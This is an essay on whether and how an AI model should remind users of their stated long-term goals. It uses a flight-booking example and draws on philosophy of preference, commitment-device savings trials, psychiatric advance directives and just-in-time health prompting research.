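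Designers of an assistant that looks up flights, like designers of a video feed, could mistake what users choose in the moment for what they want on reflection. If users dismiss reminders about savings and accept suggestions for trips, a designer who trusts usage data will remove the reminders. Users may be better off without them, or the change may serve their impulses at the expense of their considered goals.

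Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) covers about 2,000 users of Claude, the company's AI assistant. How people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their wellbeing than how much they used Claude. The link could run either way, since people who are doing well may also approach AI differently, but it is still a reason not to judge an assistant by hours of use.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume, rather than show, that Nadia's plans deserve more weight than her impulses. Their model treats system 2's preferences as the person's "actual" ones.

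### Desires about desires

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered an argument for that assumption in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People have first-order desires, such as a craving for a drug, and second-order desires about those desires, such as wanting not to be moved by the craving. Frankfurt described an unwilling addict who has both. When this addict takes the drug, he acts on a desire that he has disowned. Anyone who inferred from his purchases that he should have more of the drug would be favoring his craving over his desire not to be moved by it.

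The distinction between first-order and second-order desires supports goal reminders less than it might seem to. Nadia wants to become a nurse and she wants a weekend away. Both are first-order desires, although the nursing goal is further off. She would have a second-order desire if she had told the assistant that she hates how easily cheap fares tempt her and wishes they didn't. A remark like that is a much better reason to speak up than a savings target. But the philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is still only a desire, and it is unclear why being about another desire should give it more authority.

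The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein set a more practical standard in *Nudge* (2008). They wanted to influence people's choices in ways that made them better off "as judged by themselves". If Nadia would rather be a nurse than see the world, that preference determines what makes her better off, even if the people trying to influence her disagree.

The standard does not specify when Nadia should make the judgment. In January she would probably have welcomed the idea of a reminder in June. On the Friday evening when she is choosing flights, she might be annoyed by it. In December her verdict may depend on whether she got onto the course. Sunstein has since acknowledged that some people would be content with whichever of several outcomes they were nudged toward. The standard does not determine which way to nudge those people. If Nadia would be as happy to have taken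 the weekend as to have skipped it, her own judgment gives the assistant no reason to speak.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic trains Claude on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document about the character and conduct the company hopes the model will have. *Claude's Constitution* lists several things Claude should attend to when someone asks for help, including what the person wants from this exchange, the deeper aim behind the request, their right to make decisions about their own life, and their wellbeing. Attending to wellbeing includes giving appropriate weight to "the long-term flourishing of the user" as well as to immediate interests.

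The document dates from 21 January 2026. In late November, the web version, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, still had an almost identical preface and referred readers to the January announcement, so there was no sign of a newer version.

The passage closest to Nadia's situation is about reliance. Askell and colleagues think it is acceptable for people to rely on Claude in ways they "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can simply supply it. They add that this changes if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities. A stated goal can therefore change what counts as good help with a later request that does not mention it.

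They do not specify what Claude should then do. A user who said in March that she wanted to learn programming might ask in June for a finished script. Claude could give her the script and briefly offer to explain it, or it could give her a lesson she has no time for. OpenAI's resignation-letter example, whatever its faults, at least includes a reply the company approves.

The constitution also limits how far Claude may go. Askell and colleagues want Claude to care for users without paternalism, and they note that people generally find paternalism and moralizing disrespectful. Claude should not assume too much about what a user "really" wants. If it disagrees with how a user wants to fix a bug, it can voice its concerns but should still try to fix the bug that way. For Nadia, the closest equivalent is to find the flights and add a sentence about the course.

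In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues argue that developers have concentrated on preventing harm and should also build systems that help people flourish. The researchers come from universities and AI companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They compare a good assistant to a doctor or lawyer. People hire these professionals for their judgment as well as to carry out instructions, but still make the final decision themselves.

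One proposal is for future training to include very long interactions, so that models learn to revisit important decisions with a user and, when needed, to "resist short-term preferences that conflict with users' stated long-term goals". An assistant's memory could distinguish between kinds of preference and give long-term projects and reflective values priority over impulsive requests.

"Resist" could mean anything from adding a sentence below the fares to refusing to search for them. And an assistant that records the course as a reflective value and the weekend as an impulse has already assumed an answer to the question in dispute. Nadia might have thought about the weekend for a month and about nursing for ten minutes. Laukkonen and colleagues recognize the danger and distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorize a system to help them act in line with their higher-order goals,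 from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. They would also let people choose an assistant that just follows instructions. Because their proposal relies so heavily on authorization, it comes close to requiring advance permission.

### Whether there is a consistent person underneath

All these views assume that a person has a reflective preference for the assistant to serve. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden challenge this assumption in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They criticize a method that many behavioral economists use, often without stating it. These economists find that people choose inconsistently, attribute this to errors such as inattention or weak self-control, and then try to work out what people would have chosen without the errors. The method treats a human being as a rational agent,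 with consistent true preferences, stuck inside a faulty psychological shell.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden reply that psychology gives no reason to believe in this inner agent. They use Thaler and Sunstein's well-known example of a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever food they see first. Suppose a customer takes cake when the cake comes first and fruit when the fruit does. Even with perfect attention, memory, information and self-control, he might feel more like cake when it is in front of him. That would not be a mistake in reasoning, because how much he wants something can depend on how he comes across it. Correcting his errors does not reveal whether he truly prefers cake or fruit, and he may have no true preference between them.

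The same could be true of Nadia. In January, with a prospectus open, she thinks about her working life and wants the course more. In June, after a call from her sister, she wants the weekend trip more. Even if she remembers everything, does the sums correctly and takes all the time she needs, she may still lean toward whichever option she is thinking about. A reminder would then put her back in her January frame of mind. If she drops the trip, the designers will conclude that they helped her act on her reflective preference, when they may only have changed which option she was thinking about.

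People can also state goals they never seriously meant to pursue. Telling an assistant in January that one will save 6,000 euros, run a marathon or read more takes almost no effort. People say such things partly because they would like to be the kind of person who does them, and partly to make a good impression, sometimes even on software. Because words take so little effort, economists trust choices more, and would give more weight to Nadia's 900-euro weekend than to her remark about nursing, which took a few seconds.

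The goal may even have come from the assistant. Edelman and colleagues warn that, after long conversations with an AI system, it gets hard to tell which preferences people would have reported themselves and which were suggestions they merely accepted. If Nadia said only that nursing appealed to her, and then typed "sounds good" when the assistant proposed a target and a deadline, the assistant should not quote the figure to her in June as her own resolution.

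Defining the reflective preference more carefully does not solve the problem either. Edelman and colleagues point out that any attempt to clean up people's preferences needs outside value judgments. Someone has to decide what counts as full information, or which states of mind to exclude. If a designer disregards whatever Nadia wants when she is tired, her wish for a rest will hardly ever count.

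One reply from defenders of speaking up is that many useful reminders do not depend on an inner agent. If Nadia has forgotten her target, or thinks she can make up the 900 euros by saving 50 a month, she is wrong about a fact. Correcting her assumes only that she would rather not be wrong. Forgetting and bad arithmetic may well be the most common cases, but this reply does not cover a user who remembers the plan and books anyway.

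They can also point out that if nobody has a consistent set of underlying preferences, Nadia's request in June doesn't express her true preferences either. The flight site designed its page to make her want a trip, and an assistant that says nothing leaves that influence in place. The objection therefore counts against trusting her choices as well as against correcting them. Her request still deserves more weight, because she actually made it and it concerns her own money, while the assistant is guessing what she would want on reflection. Sugden proposes judging arrangements by the opportunities they give people, whatever those people go on to want. By that standard, the assistant can add one sentence below the fares without taking any opportunity away from Nadia.

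The problem of empty resolutions is easier to deal with, because Nadia's actions can support her words. If she moved 500 euros into a savings account every month from January to May, she chose the course five times and set aside 2,500 euros for it. Those transfers are revealed preferences as much as the booking is. A goal can therefore count as "considered" if she described it in her own words, with some detail, and has since given something up for it. People's goals do change, so even five transfers don't guarantee that she still wants to take the course.

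The assistant could also ask about the goal when she first states it. Edelman and colleagues describe a method in which a language model interviews people about what they pay attention to when making a difficult choice, to get past slogans. In one of their examples, an assistant finds that a user who asks about health cares about "vitality and joy" rather than living as long as possible. If Nadia had explained in January that she wanted to train to find steady work near her sister, a weekend with her sister would look less like a lapse. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that this line of research is still mostly theoretical.

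These replies support a modest version of the position. An assistant has a fair case for mentioning a goal that Nadia has worked toward and may have lost sight of, but a much weaker case for deciding whether she really wants the course or the weekend when she has both in mind.

### Models as judges of people's interests

An assistant that speaks up for considered goals has to estimate what a user would want on reflection, and researchers have begun to test how language models do this. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) borrows an old distinction from political theory between a delegate, who votes as the people she represents would vote, and a trustee, who uses her own judgment about what is good for them.

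The researchers had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans from varied backgrounds. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku then voted on policies on these people's behalf. As delegates, the models predicted how each person would vote. As trustees, they scored how well a yes and a no would serve the person over time, either in six five-year periods or in the short and long term. The researchers combined these scores with different weights on the future, and the higher total decided the vote. They also asked each model for its own view of every policy, with no voter specified, and called this the model's default.

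Experts largely agree on some of the policies, such as cutting carbon emissions and vaccinating schoolchildren. On these, putting more weight on the long term generally moved the votes toward the experts' view. Average support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 percent to nearly 100. GPT-4o mini was an exception. Its votes moved slightly further from the experts' view on average, mainly because its answers on tariffs and genetically modified food changed with the wording.

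On contested policies, the votes moved toward the models' own opinions:

| Model | Agreement with its default as delegate | As long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Average support for increasing immigration into the United States went from 59 to 92 percent. The shift was very uneven across voters, and in effect the models treated the people who disagreed with them most as the most mistaken about their own interests. Agreement with the models' defaults on contested issues rose from 19 to 62 percent for Republican profiles and fell from 92 to 86 percent for Democratic ones. Profiles with incomes under $50,000 moved by 22 points, and those with incomes above $100,000 moved by 5.

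On every settled question, the models' defaults already matched the expert view, so the apparent gain in wisdom on those questions and the increased bias on open ones were both shifts toward the model's default. The experiment therefore cannot show that thinking about the long term made any model wiser. Distinguishing greater wisdom from a shift toward the default would require a settled question on which a model's default was wrong.

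The voters were also imaginary, so they couldn't be asked whether they endorsed the votes cast for them. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest asking real people. All four models are now old, and voting on immigration is very different from booking a weekend. The trustees had to infer a person's interests from a biography, whereas Nadia's assistant can quote a goal she stated herself, which leaves less room for its own opinions. Those opinions can still affect whether it quotes the course or her wish to rest.

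In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have a default attitude to time. They gave 12 models a task that psychologists use with people, a series of choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. The point at which a model switched to the later sum gave its implied discount factor, which is higher for a more patient chooser. The researchers then told each model to be future-oriented or present-oriented and measured how much the factor changed. The largest possible difference was 0.33, from 0.62 to 0.95.

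Only two models, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, came close to that. GPT-4o tended to become less patient when told to think of the future. Some models gave the same answer whatever the instructions, and others answered almost at random. The two that followed instructions also chose more patiently when cast as a finance minister and less patiently when cast as someone living through a disaster. None of the 12 models changed its answers based on whether the person lived in Iran, the United States or Europe.

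When Mazyaki and colleagues told those same two models to act as an AI assistant, without mentioning time, both leaned toward the future. This is weak evidence because the sums were tiny, models have no use for money, and much more capable models have since replaced all 12. If the pattern holds in current assistants, though, they would tend to favor Nadia's savings plan even without any information about her. Designers could check for this by giving an assistant two equally detailed goals, one to save for a course and one to rest and see family, and counting how often it raises each when a request conflicts with both.

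## The case for asking permission in advance

The third position requires advance permission, so Nadia chooses which goals her assistant can raise. The assistant doesn't have to estimate what she would want on reflection, because she has already told it what to do. A tendency in the model to favor patience would therefore matter less.

Her consent also removes most of the worry about paternalism. But by June she may be tired or tempted, or may no longer want to be a nurse, and it is unclear whether an instruction she gave in January should still count.

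### Tying oneself to the mast

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders not to release him even if he begs. The philosopher Jon Elster built a theory of self-binding around the story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In his account, people bind themselves when they make one decision now so that they are more likely to carry out another later. They have to set something up in the outside world, as Ulysses did with his crew, and not just make a firm resolution.

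In his essays on what he called self-command, the economist Thomas Schelling collected everyday examples of people trying to control their own later behavior. They put the alarm clock on the far side of the bedroom, or hand over their car keys before they start drinking. In one of his harder cases, a woman asks her obstetrician before labor to withhold anesthetic even if she later asks for it. If she does ask for it, the doctor has two opposite requests from the same patient, and Schelling did not think it obvious that the doctor should follow the earlier one.

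Nadia can read the reminder about her savings and still book the flights a moment later, so permission for reminders needs less justification than permission to restrain someone, though it may also achieve less.

### Directives for a crisis

Psychiatry has tried advance permission. In a psychiatric advance directive, people write down while they are well how they want others to treat them in a future crisis. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* describes a stronger form, the self-binding directive or Ulysses contract, in which a person consents in advance to involuntary admission or treatment and cannot revoke that consent in the circumstances it was written for. Dutch law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023).

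Many people who might use such a directive like the idea. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analyzed survey answers from 565 people in the United Kingdom who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Eighty-two percent were in favor, and most of them said that illness distorts their thinking. Another 12 percent were against, and two in five of those said that their thinking when unwell was still valid. Fewer than 6 percent of the people on a charity's mailing list completed the survey, so the percentages may not hold for people with bipolar disorder in general.

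*Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomized trial, though of ordinary directives rather than self-binding ones. The trial followed 394 people in three French cities who had schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder and had been hospitalized against their will within the past year. The researchers offered half of them help from a peer worker, someone with their own experience of mental illness, in writing a directive. Over the next 12 months, hospitals compulsorily admitted 27 percent of this group and 40 percent of the other.

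Only 29 people in the group that was offered help used their directive in a crisis. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from thinking through the warning signs in advance or from the peer worker's company, and the trial cannot separate these effects.

The comparison with Nadia is limited because patients and doctors can often tell a severe episode of mania from ordinary life. There is no similar sign that Nadia is less competent on a Friday evening in June than she was in January. The psychiatric evidence supports asking people in advance what they want, but it doesn't justify an assistant ignoring a healthy adult who later objects.

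### What savers did with the offer

Experiments on savings accounts are closer to Nadia's case. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with the Green Bank of Caraga, a small rural bank in the Philippines, to design an account that locked clients' money until they reached a date or a balance they had chosen. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, so the lock was its only special feature. Clients wrote down what they were saving for, most often a celebration or school fees, and took home a certificate stating the goal.

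The bank offered the account to 710 randomly chosen clients, and 202 (28 percent) opened one. After a year, average savings among everyone who got the offer had risen by 411 pesos (about 8 dollars) more than in a control group. This difference was 81 percent of what clients had held at the start. The estimate is imprecise, and chance would produce a gap this large somewhat less than one time in ten.

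Clients used the accounts very differently, which the average doesn't show. Half of the accounts never received another deposit after the opening one. But clients left the money in 109 of the 110 accounts that reached their chosen date during the year. Either satisfaction or inertia could explain this.

Another group of clients got a home visit encouraging them to set goals and save more in their existing accounts, which is roughly what an assistant does when it brings up savings without being asked. The visits had no clear effect. The researchers could not show that the locked account raised average savings by more than the visits did, although clients offered the lock were more likely to increase their savings by any amount.

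A later experiment in the Philippines suggests that people can choose the wrong terms for their own commitments. John (2015), in *When Commitment Fails*, offered low-income savers an account that required regular deposits, with a penalty for missing them that each client set in advance. It raised average bank savings by 585 pesos over a control group, about four times the effect of an account that only restricted withdrawals. Yet 55 percent of those who signed up defaulted and paid the penalty, roughly a day's wage. Four in five had picked the smallest penalty the bank allowed. John argues that many clients knew they had trouble saving but underestimated how much, so they chose a commitment too weak to keep them depositing.

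Nadia could misjudge herself in the same way, for instance by agreeing to one reminder a month when she needs three, or to a daily one that she soon hates. As long as she can easily change the reminders, a bad choice would irritate her a little rather than lose her a day's pay.

### When the later self objects

Derek Parfit described the hardest kind of case in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973). A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse, even if he begs. In middle age he loses his ideals and asks her to revoke it.

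Most people believe that someone of sound mind can always release others from a promise made to him. If a smoker asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, the friend can reasonably refuse him later, because addiction clouds his judgment. But the Russian is of sound mind, and after thinking about it, he no longer believes in giving away the land.

Parfit suggests that the wife may still feel bound, because the man asking is not quite the man she made the promise to. He explores the view that a person's identity over time consists in connections of memory, character and intention, which can be strong or weak. If these have weakened enough, she may regard her husband as a "later self" of the young man she married, who has no power to release her. Parfit thinks this view makes her attitude more plausible but does not claim that it proves her right.

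Nadia can release her assistant from her January instruction by saying in June that she has lost interest in nursing and doesn't want to hear about it again. The assistant's position is then somewhat like that of the wife in Parfit's example, but five months seldom turn anyone into a different person, even in Parfit's loose sense, and nobody else would lose land if the assistant stopped raising the subject.

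Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, starts from the same puzzle but doesn't let any one self decide alone. In one of his examples, Fernando can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do it now, but he knows that after he retires he will want his children to have the money. Pettigrew proposes treating a person as something like a committee. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he describes himself as "an aggregate of different selves with different values". A good decision gives weight to each self, though not necessarily equal weight.

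In a later chapter of the book, Pettigrew also argues that when a past self made a sacrifice that benefits the present self, it is permissible, and sometimes required, to give weight to what the past self valued. If Nadia has 2,500 euros in June because she went without things from January to May, she has some reason to consider what she was saving for before she spends the money. It does not follow that her assistant may insist that she do so.

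Nadia's later gratitude may not show that a reminder was right, because the reminder may have helped produce it. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2022) raises this objection to Thaler and Sunstein's "as judged by themselves" standard for nudges. Someone pushed into becoming a parent will probably love the child and be glad of the push. If Nadia trains as a nurse, she may likewise approve of every reminder, partly because nursing has changed what she values. Pettigrew argues that asking people both before and after does not fix this problem. So neither her consent in January nor her thanks years later can settle whether a reminder was right, at least for a choice this important.

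### A lapse or a change of mind

Most cases are less dramatic than the Russian's. Either Nadia still wants the course and is giving in to a cheap fare, or she has changed her mind.

The philosopher Richard Holton offers a way to separate the two. *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, summarizes his account of weakness of will as the unreasonable revision of a resolution in response to the very inclinations it was meant to defeat. If Nadia resolved to save because she knows cheap flights tempt her, and drops the plan because of a cheap flight, that is a lapse. Dropping it because she failed the entrance exam would be a reasonable change of mind.

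This assumes that she made a resolution. Bruxvoort, writing in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, contrasts two people who plan to eat fried rice for lunch. One merely likes it and remains free to have quesadillas instead. The other has resolved to eat it, which includes thinking that she should not abandon the plan without good reason. "I'd like to save 6,000 euros" could express either attitude, and an assistant that treats every plan as a resolution will mistake ordinary changes of mind for lapses.

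Some evidence could help to tell them apart:

| Evidence | Suggests a lapse | Suggests a change of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers to savings | Regular until the week of the trip | Stopped in April, long before she looked at flights |
| Her reason | A sale that ends tonight | A failed exam or a job offer |
| What she says | "I really shouldn't, but..." | "I'm not applying any more" |
| After the trip | She starts saving again | She spends the rest on other things |

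The last row comes too late to help with the June request, and the other rows are fallible. Nadia might pause her transfers only because she has a large dentist's bill. Even a plain statement from her may not last, because people who give in to temptation often change their judgment at the same moment, as Holton points out. On Friday evening she may sincerely believe that she never much wanted to be a nurse.

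It is better to ask her permission when no trip is at stake. Until then, the assistant should take her at her word, because if it mistakes a lapse for a change of mind, she misses a few reminders, while the opposite mistake leaves it arguing with her about what she really wants.

### Choosing a role in advance

Permission can cover more than one goal at a time. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that companies should offer at least one widely available opt-in mode trained and evaluated for long-term well-being. Developers now rely heavily on which reply people prefer at the time. For this mode, they would also check later outcomes, such as whether users regretted a decision or made progress toward a goal, partly through optional follow-up questions days or weeks later.

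Users would choose one of three roles for the assistant. A concierge does what they ask, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them when it matters. When the assistant pushed back, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's stated goals or the evidence. The user could overrule it, change the goal or switch roles.

The requirement to give reasons is useful for Nadia. If the assistant says, "You asked me in January to help you save for the course," she knows where the reminder comes from and can say if it is out of date. The roles are less precise, because she might want a coach for her finances and a concierge for her travel, and her June flight search involves both. Anderson and colleagues accept that satisfying a user's immediate preference is a reasonable aim for many productivity tasks, and a flight search looks like one of those until someone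 connects it to her savings. The assistant can't tell whether to make that connection just because she chose "coach" from a menu.

Their paper argues for building such a mode but does not test one. A small study published in September 2026, *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, shows what people do when they can set their own terms. Zhang, Davis and colleagues gave 16 employees of a large software company a text editor with AI "partners" that could speak up while they wrote. The writers decided what each partner was for, which events should make it check whether to speak (a pause, the end of a sentence or a text selection), and what conditions had to be met for it to speak. One writer set up a "synthesis partner" to step in once the draft had presented both sides of an argument.

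The writers created 54 partners over a week by planning ahead. Some pictured the finished piece and worked out what expertise it needed, while others started from their own weaknesses. One said she had thought about where she expected to struggle. Ulysses similarly planned for his own weakness when he had himself tied to the mast before hearing the Sirens.

However, they used 35 of the 54 partners in only one writing session each. That makes sense when each piece of writing is different, but it also suggests that permission given for one occasion may not suit the next.

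The partners offered 1,100 prompts, and the writers never opened 58 percent of them. So even people who design their own interruptions don't want most of them. The unwanted prompts didn't seem to bother the writers, because each began as a small tag beside the text and faded after 15 seconds. Writers rated the help at 8.1 out of 10 on average. They said that suggestions phrased as questions left them in control, although one complained that a question is useless to someone who doesn't know what she has missed.

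One writer valued prompts that appeared when she was drifting from her goal, because they made her consider whether the goal had changed. Nadia's assistant would do better to ask her that question than to assume she has slipped.

Zhang and colleagues had no comparison group, so they cannot say whether the partners improved anyone's writing. The participants already used AI to write and had agreed to complete at least four sessions. A prompt about a missing example is also far less personal than one about a dropped ambition.

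### A permission for Nadia

Suppose that in January, after Nadia mentions the course, her assistant asks once whether she would like to hear about it again and on what terms. She might settle on these:

| Term | Nadia's instruction |
|---|---|
| Goal | Save 6,000 euros by 31 December for the nursing course. |
| Trigger | I ask for help buying something that costs more than 200 euros and isn't for the course. |
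| Content | Tell me what I would then have to save each month, and what balance you are assuming. No advice. |
| Channel | One sentence in the same conversation, below what I asked for. No texts or notifications. |
| Limit | Once per purchase and at most twice a month, unless I am about to miss a deadline I told you about. |
| Review | On 1 May and 1 September, ask whether I still want this. If I don't answer within a week, stop. |
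| Stopping | If I say "drop it", stop at once and don't ask why. |

In June the assistant finds the flights and tells the user how much she would have to save each month if she booked them. If she looks for a second trip at the end of August, it gives her the new, higher figure, so she sees how the trips add up while she can still act on it. If she gave up nursing in April, she can say so on 1 May, and the assistant won't mention it in June. If she gives it up in mid-May, she gets one unwelcome sentence in June and can end the arrangement with a two-word reply.

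Asking permission in advance also lets the user, rather than a designer, decide which of her competing goals the assistant raises. If she has given permission only for her savings plan, she could also ask the assistant to mention her wish to see more of her sister whenever she saves money by turning down a weekend away.

Letting her stop the reminders instantly weakens the arrangement as self-binding, since she can switch them off just when a fare tempts her. But if she does so to avoid being reminded of the course, she has to think about the course, and the reminders were only meant to make her do that. Someone who knows her habits could ask for a "drop it" that takes effect only the next morning.

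One objection is that people accept whatever settings they are given without reading them. If a company ticks the boxes in advance, Nadia may give permission just by tapping through a screen she hasn't read. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults, labels and interface design can still steer people who opt in, and they want auditors to check these features. Leaving the boxes empty helps only partly. Zhang and colleagues selected no triggers in advance, and the writers still switched on all three for 57 percent of their partners.

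Asking people to write their own terms avoids thoughtless consent, but few will do it without help. In the French trial, 55 percent of people offered a peer worker completed a directive, compared with 7 percent of those who only received information about directives. An assistant could provide similar help by asking Nadia a few questions. But Tinland and colleagues chose peer workers partly because clinicians might unduly influence patients, and an assistant whose maker profits from frequent use is not neutral either.

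Users who say "I want to save" but never set any terms have not necessarily agreed to hear about saving, though a company might argue that they have. People can have a goal without wanting someone else to bring it up. The Green Bank's clients were already savers, and 72 percent of them turned down an account that would have held them to a goal of their own. A locked account is a much bigger commitment than a reminder, so more of them might have said yes to reminders, but the bank could not have known which ones without asking.

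Under a strict version of this position, Nadia gets no reminders if she ignored the question in January. This is the position's main drawback, and it probably affects the people who need help most, because those who overrate their self-control see little reason to ask for a reminder. Someone who favors speaking up for considered goals will object that the assistant should not abandon people because they didn't answer a question. The best reply is that the assistant can ask again at a suitable moment, such as when Nadia next mentions the course.

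How much any of this matters depends on empirical facts. If well-timed prompts rarely change what people do, Nadia loses almost nothing when an assistant waits to be asked, and there is little point in a careful permission. If prompts do help, she loses that help when the assistant stays silent. Silence might still be better if people resent unrequested help or do the opposite of what it suggests, and permission would then be valuable only if it reduces the resentment. An assistant that could reliably recognize a good moment would have a stronger case for speaking without explicit consent, while one that guesses badly would need the limits Nadia wrote down. If reminders mainly serve the company that sends them, there is reason to question even her signed permission, because the company designed the form.

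## How health researchers design and test well-timed prompts

Health researchers have been testing well-timed prompts for more than a decade, mostly with phone apps that encourage people to walk more, sit less or stop smoking. Of the systems that have been tested, these apps are the most similar to an AI assistant that raises a user's long-term goals, because a person enrolls with an aim and the app then determines when to bring it up.

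Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues, in *Micro-Randomized Trials* (2015), distinguish "pull" support from "push" support. In pull support, a smoker opens an app for advice during a craving. This works only if she notices the craving and still wants to resist it, and Nadia has the same problem with an assistant that waits to be asked. In push support, the app uses sensors, algorithms and the smoker's own reports to determine when she needs help, and then sends it.

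A *just-in-time adaptive intervention* is a program that uses current data about a person to decide whether, when and how to send support. Hardeman, Houghton and colleagues (2019) use a definition with three conditions in *A systematic review of just-in-time adaptive interventions (JITAIs) to promote physical activity*. The support must meet a need the person has at that moment, in line with her health goals. The program must adapt the timing or content to data it has gathered since it started. It must also start the exchange, for instance by sending a notification after someone has been sitting for a long time.

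*Investigating Intervention Components and Exploring States of Receptivity for a Smartphone App* (Kramer, Künzler and colleagues, 2019) describes Ally, a chatbot tested on customers of a Swiss health insurer. Some of its messages remind people of the day's step goal, compare it with their steps so far, estimate how many more minutes they need to walk and add a tip. Apart from the tip, these messages are much like telling Nadia how much she would have to save each month.

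The Ally app calculated a new step goal for each user every day from their last nine days of walking. It set the goal at a level they would reach about 40 percent of the time if they carried on as before. Users may well have wanted to be more active, but these daily step targets were not goals they had stated themselves.

They had also joined a study of an app that promotes walking, so messages about walking can't have surprised them. Joining was a kind of advance permission, though vaguer than Nadia's, because Kramer and colleagues did not tell participants the details of the messages beforehand. People who dislike the whole idea tend not to enroll. Of 191 people who declined to use Ally, 35 did so because it collected sensor data. Many of the studies that Hardeman and colleagues reviewed recruited whoever was convenient, such as students or the researchers' own colleagues. Many users of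 a general assistant would never have signed up for such a study, and the trials cannot show how they would react.

### The parts of a prompting program

Most researchers in the field describe these programs with a framework by the behavioral scientist Inbal Nahum-Shani and colleagues. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* illustrates the framework with a program for people quitting smoking. The last column of this table applies the framework's parts to the permission Nadia wrote in January.

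| Part | Meaning | Quitting smoking | Nadia's savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distal outcome | The long-term result | Seven days in a row without smoking by week 12 | 6,000 euros by 31 December |
| Proximal outcome | The short-term result that a prompt should change | Using a self-control strategy in the past hour | No obvious choice |
| Decision points | Moments when the system chooses whether to send a prompt | Every two hours while the person is awake | Each time she asks for help buying something above 200 euros |
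| Tailoring variables | Information that guides the choice | How stressed the person reports being | The price, her balance and the date of the last reminder |
| Intervention options | What the system can do, including nothing | Suggest an easy strategy, suggest a harder one, or stay silent | Give her the new monthly figure, or stay silent |

A *decision rule* connects the tailoring variables to the options, usually as a set of if-then statements. *Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions* gives the example of an app that asks a person how strong her craving is, how confident she is that she can resist and how well she expects gambling to turn out. If her answers pass set thresholds, the app offers her help with the problem. Otherwise, it sends an encouraging message.

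A proximal outcome is hard to choose in Nadia's case. If the designers choose "she does not book the trip", they assume that the trip is a mistake, and a prompt that scares her out of a weekend she can afford will count as a success. "She checks her savings plan before paying" is more neutral, but she may have had no reason to check it. Asking her the next day whether she was glad to have heard about the course would come closer to measuring what matters, but it would mean sending her another message about the course. Researchers who study walking have an easier choice, since a few more steps rarely leave a participant worse off.

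### A complete rule for a walking prompt

A program can send good content at a bad time. Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Understanding of Just-in-Time States for Supporting Physical Activity (Project JustWalk JITAI)*, describe the right time as one when a person needs support, has an opportunity to act on it and is receptive, meaning able and willing to take in a prompt at that moment. Earlier versions of the framework included opportunity and receptivity. Park and colleagues added need because someone already meeting her step goal probably doesn't need a message about it.

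Their app can send a prompt at four times a day, three hours apart. For someone whose day starts at 8 a.m., these are 8 a.m., 11 a.m., 2 p.m. and 5 p.m. Under the full rule, the app sends a prompt only if all of these are true:

1. **Need.** At the first decision point, she missed yesterday's step goal. At the others, she is behind on today's, counting the goal as spread evenly over the day.
2. **Opportunity.** Her past steps suggest at least an 80 percent chance that she will walk in the next three hours.
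3. **Receptivity.** She has had no more than six prompts in the last 72 hours, and she walked within three hours of at least half of them.

Suppose a user's goal is 8,000 steps and her day lasts 12 hours. By 2 p.m., halfway through, she should have taken 4,000 steps but has taken 3,100, so she needs support. The app estimates an 85 percent chance that she will walk that afternoon. It has sent her four prompts in the last three days and she walked after two of them, so it sends another. The message might invite her to plan a ten-minute walk or to notice whether her muscles feel stiff. If she had walked after only one of the four prompts, the app would not have sent another.

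The opportunity condition selects times when a person would probably walk anyway. Park and colleagues acknowledge that people may not need a prompt then, but they chose a high threshold so that even a slight nudge could be enough.

Their measure of receptivity has a similar weakness, because the app can detect walking but not whether a woman welcomed the message. The measure counts her as receptive to the 5 p.m. prompt if she walks home at five every day, even if she never looks at her phone, and as unreceptive if she reads every message gratefully but can't leave her desk.

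Kramer and colleagues studied how people responded to the messages themselves. They sent Ally's prompts at random times within set hours to observe reactions in many situations and later train software to predict good moments from phone sensors. *Detecting Receptivity for mHealth Interventions* (2023) describes a later study in which such software chose the moments while people were using a coaching chatbot, improving receptivity by up to 36 percent compared with random timing. This does not show that the better-timed messages did people more good, because a person can respond to a message without benefiting from it.

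### A coin toss at every decision point

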